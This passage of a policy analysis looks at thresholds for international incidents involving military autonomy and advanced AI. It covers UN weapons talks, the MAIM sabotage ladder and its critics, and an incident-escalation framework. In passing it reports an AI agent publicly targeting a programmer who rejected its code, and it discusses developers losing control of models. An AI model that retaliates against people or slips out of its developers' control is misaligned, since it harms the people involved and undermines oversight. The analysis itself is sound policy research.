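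Rules also fail when technology makes them dangerous to follow. Before the First World War, prize law required a warship to provide for the safety of a merchant crew before sinking their ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to sink, and CNAS describes how the rule gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. Rules on markings could fail in the same way. A small boat that broadcasts its position and level of autonomy is easier to find and destroy, so its owner would have a strong reason to switch off the broadcast as soon as a crisis began.

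Even rules that fail to prevent violence may limit it. Indian and Chinese troops fought along their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several agreements, but mostly without firearms, as the agreements required. CNAS thinks this kept the death toll down. At least 24 soldiers still died in one night, most of them beaten or thrown into a freezing river.

### Autonomy that nobody can see

B cannot inspect the code in A's boat, and A would not allow it to, so B has to take A's word for any marking that shows the boat's level of autonomy. A might mark a remotely steered boat as autonomous so that it could blame the software later. Even an honest marking can mislead, because a boat may change modes during a patrol. CNAS also points out that even the operators of such systems have sometimes misunderstood what the systems were doing.

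CNAS proposes rules about behaviour. B can't check whether a boat is autonomous, but its radar can record whether the boat stayed 500 metres away. Shugart likewise recommends limiting agreements to what the other side can verify, because a rule nobody can check creates suspicion between governments that already distrust each other. On this view, a 500-metre rule should apply to every uncrewed boat, however it is steered. The markings are the weakest part of the proposals, and an agreement could leave them out.

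### Abusing the excuse

A procedure for reporting malfunctions lets a dishonest owner pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. State A could have an autonomous vessel ram State B's ship, then call the duty officer and apologise as the procedure requires. The American example in cyber doctrine showed the danger, since a believable excuse makes a deliberate attack less risky for the attacker.

Two rules could reduce this problem. First, an agreement could give weight to warnings and little or none to apologies. India's explanation came after the harm, when any owner would have a motive to invent one. A boat that signals a lost link ten minutes before it reaches B's ship gives the crew time to move, which defeats the purpose of a ramming. Second, the agreement could allow B to disable any boat that A has declared out of control. This would make the rule closer to what CNAS calls self-enforcing,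 because A would lose the boat if it made a false report.

The other is record-keeping. Suppose that A's boats spend a tenth of their time near B's ships, and that A reports ten faults in a year. If the faults are random, about one should happen near B's ships. If eight do, the odds against that happening by chance are more than a million to one. B could present these figures at the yearly review. They would not prove that A was lying, since B's own jamming might be causing the faults, but that would also be worth finding out. A single incident can't provide this kind of evidence, and a policy that treats each incident as new would miss it.

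### The Political Declaration

No government has signed an autonomous incidents agreement. The nearest text with wide support is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023. It is not legally binding, but it calls for a responsible human chain of command, and one of its ten measures asks states to be able to detect unintended behaviour in a system and shut the system down. Vergun reported 47 endorsements in late 2023, and there were 58 a year later, none of them from China or Russia.

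The declaration has led to some joint work. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a UN side event on UN Web TV, describes exchanges between experts and help for states that lack expertise. But the declaration concerns how each state builds and runs its own systems, and it includes no duty to tell a neighbour that one of them is out of control.

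Support for such statements has since weakened. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its non-binding declaration (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). Neither the United States nor China signed. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some other countries hesitate.

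### The UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they told an expert group to draw up elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month the group adopted a weaker text after American and Russian negotiators removed several safeguards, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

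Before the November review conference, 163 countries had voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer had proposed a mandate to finish a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

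The opponents got the text weakened word by word. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter report from the advocacy group Lex International, describes how it changed during the last night. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on 21 November the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by 3.30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. The resulting two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, leaves the instrument's legal force open. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while campaigners complained that the mandate was watered down.

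Even the binding protocol that the majority wanted would probably have done little for incidents between states at peace, because the talks are mainly about how the laws of war apply to weapons that choose their own targets. An autonomous incidents agreement would cover peacetime incidents such as a drifting boat or a stray missile, and it needs far fewer signatures. The United States and the Soviet Union made their incidents-at-sea agreement between themselves. India and Pakistan could cover cases like the BrahMos launch by adding cruise missiles and accidental launches to their existing agreements.

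The day before the UN conference ended, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the American and Chinese leaders had reached their own understanding. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, presented it as one of the main achievements of Donald Trump's trip to Asia. The understanding goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But human involvement would not have prevented the 2022 missile launch, which Indian officers caused by mishandling the missile, or the Black Sea collision, in which a Russian pilot was flying the fighter that hit the drone.

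## Proposed thresholds for incidents involving advanced AI

The understanding between Trump and Xi and the UN talks both concern how states use AI in their own forces. They don't cover what a state may do when it is worried about another state's AI itself. Analysts have made two kinds of proposals about that. Some discuss sabotaging AI projects that a government fears but that have not yet hurt anyone. Others deal with harm that an AI system has already done, and usually propose reporting it or calling for help.

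### Sabotaging a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang predicted that governments would sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects, a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They worry that a state could use superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, to dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals would therefore try to disable such a project before it was finished, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one.

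The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would sabotage an AI project pre-emptively, possibly before the project has harmed anyone.

The authors think this vulnerability already exists, because the largest datacentres are easy to find and very expensive to bury. They want governments to keep it stable by building datacentres far from cities, accepting inspections and agreeing not to fortify their projects. They also want each side to "clarify the escalation ladder", so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a datacentre for the start of a general war. Their example of a ladder has a separate threshold for each kind of sabotage:

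| Stage | What the state does to its rival's project |
|---|---|
| Below every threshold | Spies on developers' messages, phones and buildings |
| Past the covert sabotage threshold | Steals model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), secretly spoils training runs, makes chips fail more often |
| Past the overt sabotage threshold | Launches cyberattacks on datacentres or their power plants, deletes code |
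| Past the kinetic threshold | Strikes datacentres or power plants with weapons |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many datacentres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI |

These thresholds separate the levels of response but don't specify which of a rival's actions would lead to each one. If state B published a similar ladder of responses for patrol boats, state A would learn that a flare comes before gunfire, but not how close its boats could come before B fired a flare.

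The covert stage is also odd to announce. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. But a laboratory that mistakes sabotage for a bug learns nothing about its rival's limits. Once governments have published the ladder, a laboratory with a real bug also has a reason to suspect sabotage. This reverses the case of the steering fault on A's boat, because here the victim has to work out whether its own machine failed by itself.

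### Objections to the threat

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, assesses the idea against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The deterring state also needs the means and the will to act. The threatened loss must outweigh the rival's gain from crossing the line, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits.

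Hendrycks offered an example of a red line that he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI objects that a government waiting for this would be reacting at the last possible moment. It would also struggle to identify that moment, because AI takes over research gradually. That process was well under way by late 2026. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. A laboratory could also stay just short of "fully autonomous" research by having one person approve every experiment.

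Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. A more measurable line for AI has a different drawback. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher warned that the more concrete a line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people fear. For example, a limit on the number of chips in one building is easy to understand, but a small team with a clever method could build something dangerous while staying under it. MIRI accepts a drawback of this sort and prefers earlier lines, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres, which would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

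Governments may also misjudge what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two possible mistakes. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a project that doesn't exist, or it might overlook a new model design and do nothing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which surprised senior American officials because it had needed much less money and hardware than its American competitors. A count of chips would not have predicted it. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

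The threat of sabotage may not be very credible either. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them. Wildeford and Delaney add that a saboteur must fear retaliation. The 2018 American nuclear review left open a nuclear response to a severe non-nuclear attack, so China could not rule out escalation if it disabled an American project.

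### The authors' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line because most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to act. They also denied that deterrence needs precise lines announced in advance. In their view, states can start with ambiguous lines and clarify them through regular talks, and if the talks fail, a first act of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far. They accepted that "AGI", meaning AI with general abilities that match people's, would be too vague to serve as a threshold.

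Defenders of undefined thresholds use the American power grid as their main example. Generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without defining "sufficiently destructive", and no rival has blacked out the country. But the threat may have had little to do with that, and a blackout is sudden and obvious, unlike the automation of research. Defenders also point out that words such as "reasonable" restrain people even though the law leaves them undefined. That works partly because courts settle disputes, and the United States and China have no court that could decide whether a research programme had become unreasonable.

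*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND Corporation commentary, raises the harder objection, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, because either way it loses the project. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 points to state A, and state B's sabotage works nine times in ten. A gets nothing if it stops and an average of 1 point if it continues, less whatever it spends on the attempt. Unless the project costs more than 1 point, or B threatens something beyond the project, A should continue. Threatening to shoot down Russia's drones over Poland presents the same difficulty, since Russia never expected to get them back.

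Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a rival determined to race. It could push that rival towards less dangerous methods, force it to spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions if the rival refused to negotiate. This is more modest than claiming that the threat would deter superintelligence, and easier to defend. They also argue that any race to superintelligence carries the danger of early attacks based on bad intelligence, with or without MAIM. That is fair, although a published threat of sabotage could make such attacks seem more normal.

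Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, sorts the arguments into three premises and puts a probability on each:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- China would then delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage (about 60 per cent).
- The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

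Multiplying them gives roughly 25 per cent. As he says, the premises affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. Delaney also defends ambiguity by arguing that Russia would send more aircraft and drones into NATO airspace if it were sure of going unpunished. That may be true, but three cruise missiles entered Poland in November 2026 despite NATO's ambiguity.

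Some researchers at RAND would rather make sabotage less rewarding than threaten it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurances. This approach conflicts with MAIM, which works only while projects remain easy to damage. No government appears to have publicly adopted either approach.

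### A classified plan with a vaguer public version

In July 2026 Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, looked at the same sabotage from the victim's side. More than 20 specialists from industry, government and research had helped them choose priorities, and a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI was among the most important. They recommend that Washington write its policy in two parts:

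- a detailed framework, mostly classified, to guide officials when a foreign state steals model weights, attacks a datacentre or coerces an AI company's staff;
- a short public statement, deliberately less specific, to influence what rivals decide.

Private companies own most of these systems, and the government has never announced what it would do if a foreign state attacked them. Gekker and colleagues think this encourages foreign states to test how it would respond. They want the framework to base the severity of responses, such as sanctions or diplomatic measures, on the type of attack, without publishing a fixed list of penalties. They also want it to specify how officials should act when they know who was responsible but cannot prove it in public.

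Writing the classified part first would help because the vague public version would then conceal an actual decision, which Teige thought NATO lacked in its dispute over firing above Ukraine. Officials would also need to improvise less in front of reporters.

The penalties are the weakest part of these proposals. The weights of a leading model represent billions of dollars of research, so a thief may decide that stealing them is worth the sanctions. In the worked example about A's patrol boats, a very vague threshold with a light penalty encouraged A to go as far as it could. Rivals will also judge a vague statement by past behaviour, and Washington announced no penalty for the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025. Gekker and colleagues mention another risk, that attackers will learn which AI systems are worth attacking if a state names certain ones as strategic.

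Washington would struggle to follow both this advice and MAIM. If Chinese hackers sabotaged an American training run, the attack would be an expected warning on the MAIM ladder but a hostile act that calls for punishment under the new policy. A firm promise to punish sabotage would make China less willing to attempt it, weakening the mutual threat on which MAIM depends. The government would have to choose between the two before publishing anything.

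### Sorting harm that has already happened

The framework by Gomez and colleagues starts from an incident instead of a feared project. When they write "escalate", they mean bringing in international coordination, and retaliation plays no part. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing laws leave this field out?
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even before any harm.
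4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. Has harm of a recognised type occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

They then tried the criteria on ten incidents.

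| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Espionage by a state-sponsored group using AI; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted where AI developers collect training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
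| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets; a company's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The military case failed the second criterion because existing regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, excludes systems used only for military purposes, so the result does not show how serious the incident was. But Gomez and colleagues escalated two Russian operations linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The exclusion therefore depends on what the AI was doing rather than who was behind it. If A's fisheries agency had operated the boat that rammed B's ship, the ramming might have counted.

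The framework also omits intent. Gomez and colleagues reason that an assessor can rarely establish intent early on and doesn't need to know it to decide whether other countries should be involved. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which governments must report certain diseases whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent is easier because the response, like Poland's policy of shooting down drones, is not a punishment.

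Ten incidents are too few to validate the criteria, and the researchers chose the incidents and judged the results themselves. The two cases of psychological harm and deepfakes show how much depends on judgement. The researchers escalated both after grouping many small harms together, although neither case reached "severe" in any category of their scale.

### Adding small harms together

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. They are easy to check, but they apply to "a single incident", and the law has no rule for adding up harm across incidents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok. Users produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak, but no single image would come near either threshold.

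Rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks and other financial firms, require firms to group computer failures that share a root cause. The rules also use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours, so that firms report incidents that fall short of a disaster.

Counting in this way is a direct answer to salami tactics. Suppose that software agents operated from state A disrupt a hospital in state B once a month. Each disruption seriously harms 6 patients and causes $90 million of damage. B has borrowed California's thresholds and can add up the incidents in three ways:

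| What B adds up | Highest number of people harmed | Highest damage | Does A cross a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each incident alone | 6 | $90 million | Never |
| All related incidents in the past six months | 36 | $540 million | Never |
| All related incidents in the past year | 72 | $1.08 billion | Yes, in month nine, when the number harmed reaches 54 |

If B judges each incident alone, A could harm 50 people every month, or 600 a year, without crossing the threshold. If B adds up the harm over a year, A can harm only 50 people that year without crossing it. The length of the period matters as much as the threshold, because a six-month count would let A harm 50 people every six months indefinitely.

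A published total would still let A plan to harm exactly 50 people a year. B could keep the total slightly vague, since in the worked example a narrow range of possible thresholds restrained A more than an exact one did. NATO's language on "cumulative" cyber activity is much vaguer. It gives neither a total nor a period, so a rival can't tell whether the allies are counting at all.

B also has to decide which incidents to group together. Financial firms group them by root cause, which works even when nobody knows who was responsible. But A could avoid having its incidents grouped this way by using software agents in March and drones in April. Grouping by owner would prevent this, though B would then have to attribute every incident. Neither method requires B to prove intent. If the same fault harms patients nine times, A had eight chances to correct it, so B can reasonably object even if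 every incident was an accident.

The count depends on reliable reports, but Gomez and colleagues note that AI developers see most of the warning signs and have the least reason to report them. Some harms also never stop, so a running total would always stay above the threshold. For those harms, they suggest watching for unusual changes, as banks do with fraud. A government could do the same with stray drones, accepting that two a month may be normal near a war and responding when the number jumps to eight.

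### What governments had announced by December 2026

Existing rules, such as SB 53 in California and the AI Act in the EU, mostly specify when companies must report to a regulator. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" generally means that harm has already occurred. Gomez and colleagues criticise both laws for this, since a developer may learn that someone has stolen its model long before it learns of any resulting harm. Neither law commits a government to a response against another state. Gekker and colleagues note that a US national security memorandum of October 2024 made protecting American AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority". However, the US government has not declared any consequences for such spying.

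Britain has made the broadest new proposal. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the British prime minister wanted to broker a global agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) asks all nations to support this principle. The resulting "Manchester Compact" would also cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks and the beneficial use of AI. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) also lists incident reporting among its main elements.

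According to Faisal, the government's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham the day before that developers have no known way to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". Burnham cited evidence that hackers had used AI the previous week to attack the government department that handles benefits and pensions, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. He intends to seek the international agreement before introducing a dedicated British law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger rules at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

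The principle that "humans must remain in control" is not yet a threshold, because governments could disagree about whether a laboratory with one person approving its agents' work had breached it. The part on disclosure could be more useful after an incident. If companies report only to their own regulators, B may learn nothing about why A's agent damaged a hospital. If governments also share these reports with each other, B could compare A's explanation with a record, and A could routinely report a fault without appearing to confess to an attack. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, whose cooperation would matter most, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding.
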